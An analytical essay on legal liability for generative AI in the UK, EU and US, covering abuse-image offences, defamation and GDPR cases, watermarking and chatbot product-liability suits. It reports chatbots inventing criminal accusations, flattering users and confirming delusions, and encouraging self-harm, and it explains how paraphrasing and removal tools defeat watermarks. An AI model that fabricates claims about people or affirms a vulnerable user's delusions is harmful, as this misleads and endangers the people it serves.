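The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply anything "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, including a program or an online service, but the offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Individuals face up to five years in prison, and a director who consents to a company's offence is guilty too. A supplier has a defence if it neither knew nor had cause to suspect that the item was made or adapted for that use.

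The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that this offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It targets offenders who optimise existing models, for example by training them on abuse imagery. The offence's wording supports that reading, because an ordinary image model isn't made or adapted to create such imagery.

Two other offences in the Act could be more troublesome for developers. Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers tools that a reasonable person would consider were made or supplied for creating fake intimate images, so a company can't protect itself just by calling its product a photo editor. The other offence, according to the law firm Wiggin, is creating or supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds that ministers can now make regulations on illegal AI-generated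 content, after doubts about whether the Online Safety Act covered every AI system.

In Germany, a prosecutor could try to treat the provider of a general model as an accomplice to the user's crime. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and legal scholars analysed hypothetical cases. Only an individual, such as a researcher or a company's legal representative, can be guilty, and carelessness isn't enough. But prosecutors can rely on conditional intent, which means that the provider foresaw the crime as a real possibility and accepted it, even without wanting it to happen.

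| Fact | Effect on the provider's criminal liability, according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The model has state-of-the-art safeguards | Aiding and abetting is unlikely if the remaining risk is tolerable |
| It has outdated safeguards or none | May show that the provider accepted the risk |
| The terms of use forbid child abuse material | No protection, and may show that the provider foresaw the risk |
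| Users download the model | Safeguards must be state of the art at the time of download |
| The provider hosts the model | Safeguards must be state of the art at every request |
| Another party has modified the model | Liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last |

The terms-of-use argument seems overstated. A ban in the terms shows that the provider foresaw misuse, but it is poor evidence that the provider accepted it. German courts have been reluctant to punish suppliers of ordinary commercial services for assisting a crime when they merely thought that some customer might commit one. The argument is stronger if a company forbids the material in its terms, reads reports that users are producing it and still adds no filter.

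Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also suggest that risk assessments under the AI Act could help to prove what a provider knew. A company that left the risk out of its documents for this reason would be making a mistake, because a large developer could hardly persuade a court that it had never heard of the problem, and the documents are also its best evidence that it acted.

### Testing for material that is illegal to create

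The law required developers to stop their models from producing child sexual abuse material, but made it risky to test whether they had succeeded. Developers normally test safeguards by attacking them and counting the failures, and with this material every failure may create an illegal image. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) explains that for this reason British developers couldn't safety-test their models for such material.

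Under the Act's technology testing defence, a UK minister can authorise particular organisations, including technology companies and child protection charities, to possess image generators for purposes such as finding out what the models can do. A start-up that tests its model without permission is not protected, even if its intentions are good. This restriction is sensible because otherwise anyone caught with such material could claim to be a tester, but small developers will benefit only if the government processes applications quickly.

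The EU's new ban doesn't apply where a country's law recognises a "without right" defence. A recital gives red-teaming to check compliance with the ban as an example of conduct the defence could cover, though INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) calls the defence limited. Because the defence depends on national law, a laboratory with offices in two EU countries might be able to run such a test in one but not the other.

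Without permission, a developer can still test indirectly in some ways. It can check whether a filter stops a written prompt before the model generates anything, and it can compare training files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Neither method shows what the model would produce if the filter failed, so they can't fully replace a direct test.

### Defamation by a model

Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, a private individual who sues generally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

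In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, had embezzled money from the group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company in Walters v. OpenAI, for several independent reasons. Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and soon established that the accusation was false, so he couldn't reasonably have taken it as fact. Walters also hadn't shown that he lost anything or that OpenAI was at fault.

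The last reason matters most for design. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a model it knew could invent facts. The court thought this argument would make a developer liable for any error, however much care it took. Walters had not identified a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken but OpenAI had not. A future claimant could make a stronger case by identifying one, such as checking accusations of crime against a cited source before the user sees them.

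The ruling is less helpful to a company whose users have more reason to believe the output. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary above its search results wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts, a kind of loss Walters did not have.

Ignoring a complaint also weakens a developer's legal position. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot falsely tied him to the attack on the US Capitol and continued to make false claims months after he complained. Meta settled that August, so no court decided whether its response was too slow.

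German law makes it easier to stop a false statement because a claimant doesn't need to prove fault to get an injunction. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok generated a false claim that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. xAI's general care in training Grok wouldn't have been a defense.

### Accuracy under the GDPR

People in the EU can also challenge false statements about them under the GDPR, even if the statements don't damage anyone's reputation. Personal data must be accurate, and a controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate, considering the purpose for which it uses them.

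When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false claim that he had murdered two of his sons, mixed with correct details about his home town and family. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator in March 2025. OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes is a weak defence under the GDPR, because a taskforce of European regulators concluded in 2024 that such warnings help users but don't satisfy the accuracy principle.

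Correcting one statement is difficult for the same reason that removing one page of training data from a trained model is. Filtering out the person's name is quick, but it also blocks answers about other people with that name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim. A better remedy would be to let the model look people up in reliable sources and train it to report when it finds nothing.

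### A duty to tell the truth

Most false statements are not about an identifiable person. If a chatbot invents a scientific reference or misdates a treaty, nobody can sue for defamation or rely on the GDPR. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call such output "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident text that contains subtle errors, omissions or bias. Each error may be trivial, but they fear that together the errors will gradually damage science, education and public debate.

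In "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?", Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found that existing European duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular professions, institutions or kinds of harm, and rarely to the developers of general chatbots. They therefore propose a legal duty on developers to build models that tell the truth. They want the public and relevant experts to help decide what is true, so that companies don't decide alone.

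One objection to a duty to avoid false outputs is that truth is often contested. Whether a tax cut was fair, for example, doesn't have a right answer in the same way that the boiling point of water does. Public participation would make an answer to a disputed question more legitimate, but not more accurate. A duty could still cover questions with settled answers and require models to present the main positions on disputed questions.

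The other objection is that officials could abuse such a duty to suppress opinions they dislike. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examines 409 laws and policies on misinformation. Early laws relied heavily on broad bans on false information, and courts in India and Mongolia have struck down measures that let authorities decide what was true. Newer measures increasingly target specific harms such as deepfakes and election interference. In the United States, a broad duty of truth would probably fail because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that even deliberate lies don't automatically lose First Amendment protection.

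These objections are much weaker against a duty about how developers train and test their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) shows that common tests reward guessing. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point if it guesses, and no chance if it admits ignorance. The paper proposes deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. A regulator could require developers to use and publish tests of this kind without ruling on any disputed claim.

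### Marking synthetic content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers and deployers of AI systems to disclose that AI made content, but it doesn't require the content to be true. Because these duties apply to AI systems, a company that only publishes model weights may leave disclosure to the company that builds a product with them.

| Situation | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
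|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot talks to someone | Provider | Make sure the person knows it is AI, unless that is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| A system generates audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output in a form that software can detect | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Someone uses AI to make a deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that it is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
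| Someone publishes AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose it, unless a person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

Providers don't have to mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing, such as spelling checkers. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine for failing to mark output is 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same as for model developers.

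The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code on how to achieve this, and that companies outside the code should document why their own methods are good enough. Drafts of the code combined two techniques. Signed metadata is attached to the file and can record which tool made an image and when, but it is lost in a screenshot. An invisible watermark changes the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot, but it carries much less information.

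A text watermark works through the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a method in which software uses each preceding word fragment to sort the possible next fragments into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector programmed with the sorting rule can find the watermark by counting the green fragments.

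If half of all fragments are green, a human text of 200 fragments contains about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A watermarked text might contain 140, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the average. The chance of a human text containing that many is below one in 100 million. If someone paraphrases the watermarked text and only 80 of the original fragments keep their watermark, about 70% of those 80 and half of the other 120 will be green. The expected green count then falls to 56 + 60 = 116, or 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A detector with a threshold low enough to flag this text would also wrongly flag roughly one human text in 80.

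Image watermarks have a similar weakness. In *UnMarker*, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner (2025) tested a removal tool against seven watermarking schemes. The tool needed no access to the detector or knowledge of the scheme, yet after its use even the most robust watermark was detectable in only 43% of images. Watermarks are therefore useful for labelling content from people who aren't trying to hide its origin, such as an advertiser or a careless newsroom, but offer little protection against a determined fraudster. A missing watermark is no evidence that a picture is real.

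### What prevention costs

Every filter misses some unlawful requests and blocks some lawful ones. Llama Guard 4 is a Meta filter whose categories include child sexual exploitation, sexual content and defamation. According to its 2025 model card, on English text it caught 69% of the content it was supposed to catch and wrongly flagged 11% of the rest. When the prompt contained a single image, it caught 41% and wrongly flagged 9%.

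At the rates for English text, if ten of 10,000 requests are unlawful, the filter catches about seven of them. It also flags about 1,100 lawful requests, or nearly 160 for every unlawful one it catches. It may well flag a smaller share of lawful requests in ordinary use, because test sets tend to contain many borderline cases. Newer filters may also do better. But whenever unlawful requests are rare, a filter will still flag many lawful requests for each unlawful one it catches.

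Those lawful requests might come from a doctor who needs an anatomical drawing, a novelist writing about abuse or a journalist checking an accusation of fraud. Libel is especially hard to filter because an accusation looks the same whether it is true or false.

The law gives developers more reason to avoid missing an unlawful request than to avoid blocking a lawful one. Generating a prohibited image can contribute to a fine of up to 7% of turnover, while refusing a doctor's lawful request for a drawing usually loses the developer only a little goodwill. Developers will therefore tend to block too much. That preference is clearly right for child abuse material, but not for defamation and political argument. Regulators could reduce overblocking by asking developers to report how many lawful requests their filters block as well as how many unlawful ones they miss.

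## Lawsuits over defective design in American courts

Americans who blame a chatbot for a death or a breakdown mostly rely on state product liability and negligence law, which is much older than the statutes on companion chatbots. They have to show that the design was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Strict liability also requires that the chatbot be a product, while negligence requires that the developer owed a duty of care. Most claimants plead both, because a court that refuses to call software a product may still allow the negligence claim.

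In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with companion characters on Character.AI, an app then rated suitable for 12-year-olds. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on most elements of a design claim in her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Conway was deciding only whether to dismiss the suit, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no court has found that they are.

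### Product or service

Strict liability developed for physical goods such as cars and water heaters, and American courts generally don't apply it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. A chatbot can convey ideas like a book and also be used as a technical tool like a chart.

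Courts also disagree about whether apps are products. Conway cited a California court that considered Facebook more like a service than a product, and a federal judge in the same state who examined social media features one by one and accepted that some could support a product claim. She also cited a Florida court that treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, California judge McLaughlin (2023) tentatively ruled that alleging that Uber's app is a product was enough for a claim to proceed, and left the evidence for later.

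Garcia complained about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained about design choices, including the lack of age checks and characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms. Conway treated the app as a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app".

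Lawyers have read this sentence in different ways. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that the court agreed that Character.AI was a product, without mentioning the limit at that point. Morrison Foerster's title, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, is even broader, although the article quotes the limit in full. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide, follows the order more closely because it separates the chatbot's design from the content of individual messages.

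The narrow reading is right, but the line between design and content is hard to draw for a language model. An age check is clearly design. Excessive agreement with the user results from training, yet it can be detected only by reading what the model writes. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If that were always enough, almost any sentence from a chatbot could count as a design defect, and her limit would exclude very little.

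No higher court will resolve the problem in this case. Conway refused permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any ruling on the merits. The order does not bind other courts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope.

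### Duty, and who owes it

In Florida a defendant normally has no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless it has taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia argued that control over the app was enough, but Conway found no authority for that. She did accept the argument that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk.

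Conway's comments on Google are more relevant to a developer whose model ends up inside somebody else's app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. Conway said it wouldn't be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia's claim could continue because she alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google later supplied computing services tailored to the start-up.

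By that reasoning, a developer that sells standard access to its model is in a better position than one whose engineers help build a companion app. But standard access is no defence if the model itself is defective.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product's design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, rely on this test in their lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the complaint says he started using ChatGPT as a study aid. Few parents expect a study aid to discuss methods of suicide with their child. The test is much less useful for technical questions,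 such as how often a filter may fail, because ordinary consumers have no expectations about them.

The risk-utility test compares the danger of a design with its benefits. Courts consider the three factors in Learned Hand's test, which are the probability of harm, its severity and the cost of preventing it. They also consider whether a safer design was feasible and what users would have lost with it. Industry custom can be evidence of what was feasible, but it isn't conclusive.

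Many states also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a specific, feasible change that would have reduced the risk. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015. California lets claimants use either test. If they choose risk-utility and show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists whether this kind of analysis suits language models as an open question in the ChatGPT cases. Retraining a model to agree with users less may change its behaviour elsewhere, whereas an engineer can propose a different bracket for a car seat without changing the rest of the car. But developers release new versions every few months, and each version is a working alternative to the others. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the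 model then behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users too much. A claimant harmed by that update could point to the previous version as the safer design. The Raines couldn't make that argument, because their son died about two weeks before the update came out.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million harm from 10% to 4%. The expected yearly loss falls from $5 million to $2 million. The safeguard saves $3 million, which is $1 million more than it costs, so leaving it out would be hard to defend.

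The result depends heavily on the two probabilities.

| Yearly chance of harm without the safeguard | Yearly chance with it | Expected saving | Saving minus the $2 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | $3 million | $1 million |
| 7% | 4% | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| 10% | 7% | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| 14% | 4% | $5 million | $3 million |

The safeguard is worth its cost only if it reduces the risk by more than four percentage points. A claimant's expert who puts the original risk at 10% would therefore find it worthwhile, but a developer's expert who puts that risk at 7%, or who thinks the safeguard is half as effective, would not.

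Experience won't quickly show whether the yearly risk is 10% or 4%. At 10%, the company would still have a 35% chance of going ten years without the harm, and at 4% it would have a 66% chance. A decade without an accident would therefore be weak evidence for either figure, and no chatbot stays on the market unchanged for that long.

The cost is uncertain too. If the safeguard also blocks lawful conversations worth $1.5 million a year to users, its full cost is $3.5 million, which is more than it saves. Juries don't have to do this arithmetic and often don't, but expert witnesses argue about the same quantities.

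When the evidence is this uncertain, the burden of proof can decide the case. If a jury can't tell whether the original risk was 7% or 10%, the company loses in California, because it has to justify its design. In a state where the claimant must prove that an alternative design was reasonable, the same uncertainty favours the company.

### Causation and damage

The claimant must show that the particular defect caused the injury, which is harder than showing that the person used the chatbot heavily. If the alleged defect is a missing age check, for example, the family must show that a check would probably have kept the child out or directed the child to a safer version. This is difficult to show if the child, at 14, would have entered a false birthday.

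Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide because they regarded it as the person's own act. A developer can also point to earlier illness, family trouble or other websites as causes. The claimant doesn't need to rule out all of these, since a harm can have several legal causes. In California, the claimant only has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm.

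Chat logs make part of this easier to test than in most cases. An expert could replay the recorded conversation many times on the original model and on a version with the missing safeguard added, then count how often each one encourages self-harm or directs the user to help. This would show how the safeguard changes the output, but not how the user would have reacted. It also requires access to the original model and the logs. Garcia testified that Character Technologies had withheld her son's final messages from her as trade secrets, although her lawyers had seen them.

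Since January 2026, California law has prevented a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that its design did not cause the harm.

Courts are familiar with damages for death or physical injury. Claims for psychological harm alone are harder, because courts worry about how to verify the harm and how many people might sue. Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She thought the alleged conduct wasn't outrageous enough in the legal sense, and it had been directed at Garcia's son while Garcia wasn't present.

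### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The largest group of chatbot suits is in San Francisco. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 cases from across California in a single proceeding, JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did the bank representing the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son.

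The number of suits has grown quickly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported about two dozen in July and said plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 16 October the campaign group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

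The petition for coordination covered eight cases, all involving GPT-4o. Five concerned deaths, and two of the dead were under 18. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released the model without reasonable safety testing and designed it to make users psychologically dependent. The left-hand column below lists the features they blame, and the other two outline how each argument about an alternative design might go.

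| Alleged design fault | A possible alternative | A likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that accumulates intimate details | Stop using stored details to personalise chats with a user who seems delusional | Memory may also help the model notice that someone is getting worse |
| Mannerisms that suggest human empathy | Plainer language, with no claims to have feelings | Many users want warmth, and some may benefit from it |
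| Excessive agreement with users | Train the model to challenge delusions | Nobody has an agreed measure of how much agreement is too much |
| Repeated attempts to prolong the conversation | Suggest a break and stop asking follow-up questions | Follow-up questions are useful in ordinary work |
| Availability at all hours | Limit the length of sessions | A person in crisis at 4 a.m. may have nobody else to talk to |

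The objection about availability is probably the strongest of these, and a claim based on availability alone would be weak. The claim about excessive agreement is more promising, because OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, which shows that it could detect and correct the problem.

None of these allegations has been proved, and the court doesn't appear to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

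### OpenAI's defences

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed their son's death on misuse of ChatGPT. It said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he broke its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards.

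The evidence of earlier illness and repeated referrals could help OpenAI on causation. The misuse argument is weaker, because manufacturers are expected under product liability law to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it was foreseeable that teenagers would ignore the terms. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A claimant can use that admission to argue that 100 referrals don't prove the design was safe if the safeguard failed when the user most needed it.

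OpenAI has since added parental controls. Courts differ on whether a jury may treat such later improvements as evidence of a defect. California's Supreme Court allowed this in strict liability cases in 1974. The federal rules of evidence prohibit it, but if the company denies that a safer design was feasible, a claimant can use the improvement to show that it was. The parental controls could therefore help claimants more in the San Francisco proceeding than in a federal court.

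The question of duty is harder when the case involves violence against other people. A woman is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. That is a good answer to a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, but a less complete answer to a design claim. A design claim concerns the general risk of a model that helps people plan violence, so it does not require OpenAI to have known about this particular man.

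### Lyons v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate's suit is part of the San Francisco proceeding. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court (Lyons v. OpenAI), alleging that GPT-4o had confirmed his delusions over hundreds of hours of conversation.

His estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, argue that ChatGPT failed to recognise signs of mental illness and end the conversation, even though OpenAI had built similar precautions for other topics. If they can prove that, it would help show that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI could reply that a request on a forbidden topic is much easier to recognise than a delusion.

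On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case. OpenAI had argued only that the case overlapped too much with the one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The law firm's listing, "Motion to Dismiss Denied", is accurate but could mislead, because Seeborg didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design was defective.

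His reasons are still useful to anyone framing a design claim. He pointed out that whether the model encouraged a user to harm himself and whether it encouraged him to harm someone else may be separate questions. A developer might have known about one risk and not the other, and a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the developer knew or should have known.

### The K.G.M. verdict

In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young woman known as K.G.M. Both companies disputed the verdict. It may well affect what companies will pay in settlements, but it doesn't bind other courts. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls it a significant precedent for thousands of similar suits, but only a published appeal ruling could set a legal precedent.

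The verdict is also narrower than some supporters of claims against AI developers might hope. The judge overseeing California's social media cases rejected the strict product liability claims in 2023 but let negligence claims continue, so the jury did not have to find that Instagram or YouTube is a product. SCOCAblog argues that California should extend product liability to platform features, which the verdict did not do.

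For AI developers, the case shows that a jury can accept that software features caused psychological harm, even when the user also had other problems. Chatbot plaintiffs face a different difficulty, because their complaints nearly always depend partly on what the chatbot wrote. K.G.M.'s lawyers could blame features such as endless scrolling without relying on any particular post.

### Section 230

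Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". It is the main reason Facebook isn't liable for most of its users' posts. Anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing the information counts as its provider, and Section 230 doesn't protect them from liability for it.

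A developer's best argument is that a language model recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. Courts have protected "neutral tools" that let users produce unlawful content, and a chatbot generates nothing without a prompt. The argument is fairly convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word.

The Section 230 defense is much less convincing when the model composes a new reply to a suicidal teenager, because nobody else wrote that reply and the developer trained the model that produced it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, have said they don't think it protects generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested in a 2023 hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside it, though his remark isn't binding.

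Claimants can also sue over a product's design, which doesn't depend on who wrote the words. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The claim concerned Snap's own design and didn't treat the company as a publisher. A claim over a chatbot's missing age check fits that reasoning well. OpenAI pleaded Section 230 against the Raines, but Conway didn't discuss it in the Garcia order.

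### The First Amendment

Character Technologies relied mainly on a free speech defense. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive information. The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She left open whether the output was protected.

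She thought the company had compared its product to video games and social media without explaining the comparisons. She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice if they let a language model decide which posts are hateful. If no human chose the message, there may be nobody whose expression the law needs to protect.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls her answer unfortunate, and the *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech group, warns that delay in resolving the issue would chill expression. The strongest argument for their position is that someone who asks a chatbot to explain both sides of a war receives ideas, whether or not a person chose each word. If that exchange had no protection, a state could punish a developer because its model criticised the governor.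 A court should therefore probably accept that much chatbot output is protected.

First Amendment protection for a chatbot's output wouldn't defeat every claim. A duty to check ages or interrupt long sessions applies whatever opinion the chatbot expresses, so a court could uphold it much more easily than liability for a particular sentence. The defence is strongest when the claimant objects to the chatbot discussing suicide at all.

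Even encouraging suicide may be protected speech. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide as a violation of free speech, but upheld the ban on assisting it. Four of the original eight ChatGPT suits rely on a California law that makes it a crime to aid or encourage suicide. OpenAI could cite the Minnesota ruling to challenge the ban on encouragement, although the ruling doesn't bind California's courts. The ruling would help much less if a chatbot gave a particular person practical instructions.

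### Bills that would settle the question

Testifying in September 2025, Garcia asked Congress to protect state product liability law and to make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI products. Later that month, the two senators who had led the hearing, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill would limit contract terms that waive this liability and let states adopt stronger protections. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

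The bill would settle whether a model is a product or a service, which would save claimants a good deal of time. A jury would still have to decide whether a particular design was unreasonably dangerous, using the same uncertain probabilities. The bill also could not override the First Amendment, so a developer could still defend its model's words as speech even if the statute classified the model as a product.

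Other proposals are narrower. In 2023 Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed removing Section 230 protection from claims about generative AI. Republican senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would instead shield developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. Such a shield is more reasonable when the user is a doctor, who can check a model's answer against medical training, than it would be for a 14-year-old.

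## Strict product liability in the European Union

The EU already treats AI systems as products, as the AI LEAD Act would in the United States. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) classifies software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. A recital lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their providers as manufacturers.

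The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", so a product launched on 9 December would have come under neither directive, because the old one covers only products launched before that date. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

A chatbot launched before the new directive applies stays under the old rules, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. But if an update or the system's own learning substantially modifies the chatbot, the modified version counts as newly supplied, according to a recital in the new directive. A company that replaces the model behind an old chatbot with a very different one in 2027 will therefore probably bring the chatbot under the new directive.

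### Which countries have transposed it

Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

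Germany has since joined the first group. Its new law covers apps, cloud services and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is likely to be late. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A delay matters because a claimant can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian court would have to apply existing Austrian law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. Someone who loses compensation because of the delay may be able to sue the state instead, but that means a second lawsuit. Januschewsky sensibly advises Austrian software makers to prepare as if the new rules already applied.

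### A wrong dose

Suppose a German company launches an app in February 2027 that helps patients manage their medicines. The app uses a language model that an American developer runs on its own servers. A woman asks how often to take methotrexate for her arthritis. Patients with arthritis take it once a week, and daily doses can kill. The app tells her to take it every day. She spends three weeks in hospital, loses €5,000 in wages and later needs treatment for an anxiety disorder.

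The company's first defence might be that the app gave her information. According to a recital, information is not a product, so the directive shouldn't apply to the content of an e-book, for example. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

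The woman can answer that the app produced the advice by running, and that nobody wrote it. The same recital treats software as a product partly because it can cause damage "through its execution". Hers is the better argument, because a dosing app that gives wrong doses has failed at its main function. The argument is weaker against a general chatbot that accurately repeats a mistake from a web page. The recital doesn't explain how to separate these cases, so the Court will probably have to decide.

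### Whom she can sue

She can sue the app company, because it made the product and sells it under its own name. She can also sue the American developer as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the app defective. Each company would be liable for the full amount, so she could collect all of it from whichever could pay and leave the two to settle their shares.

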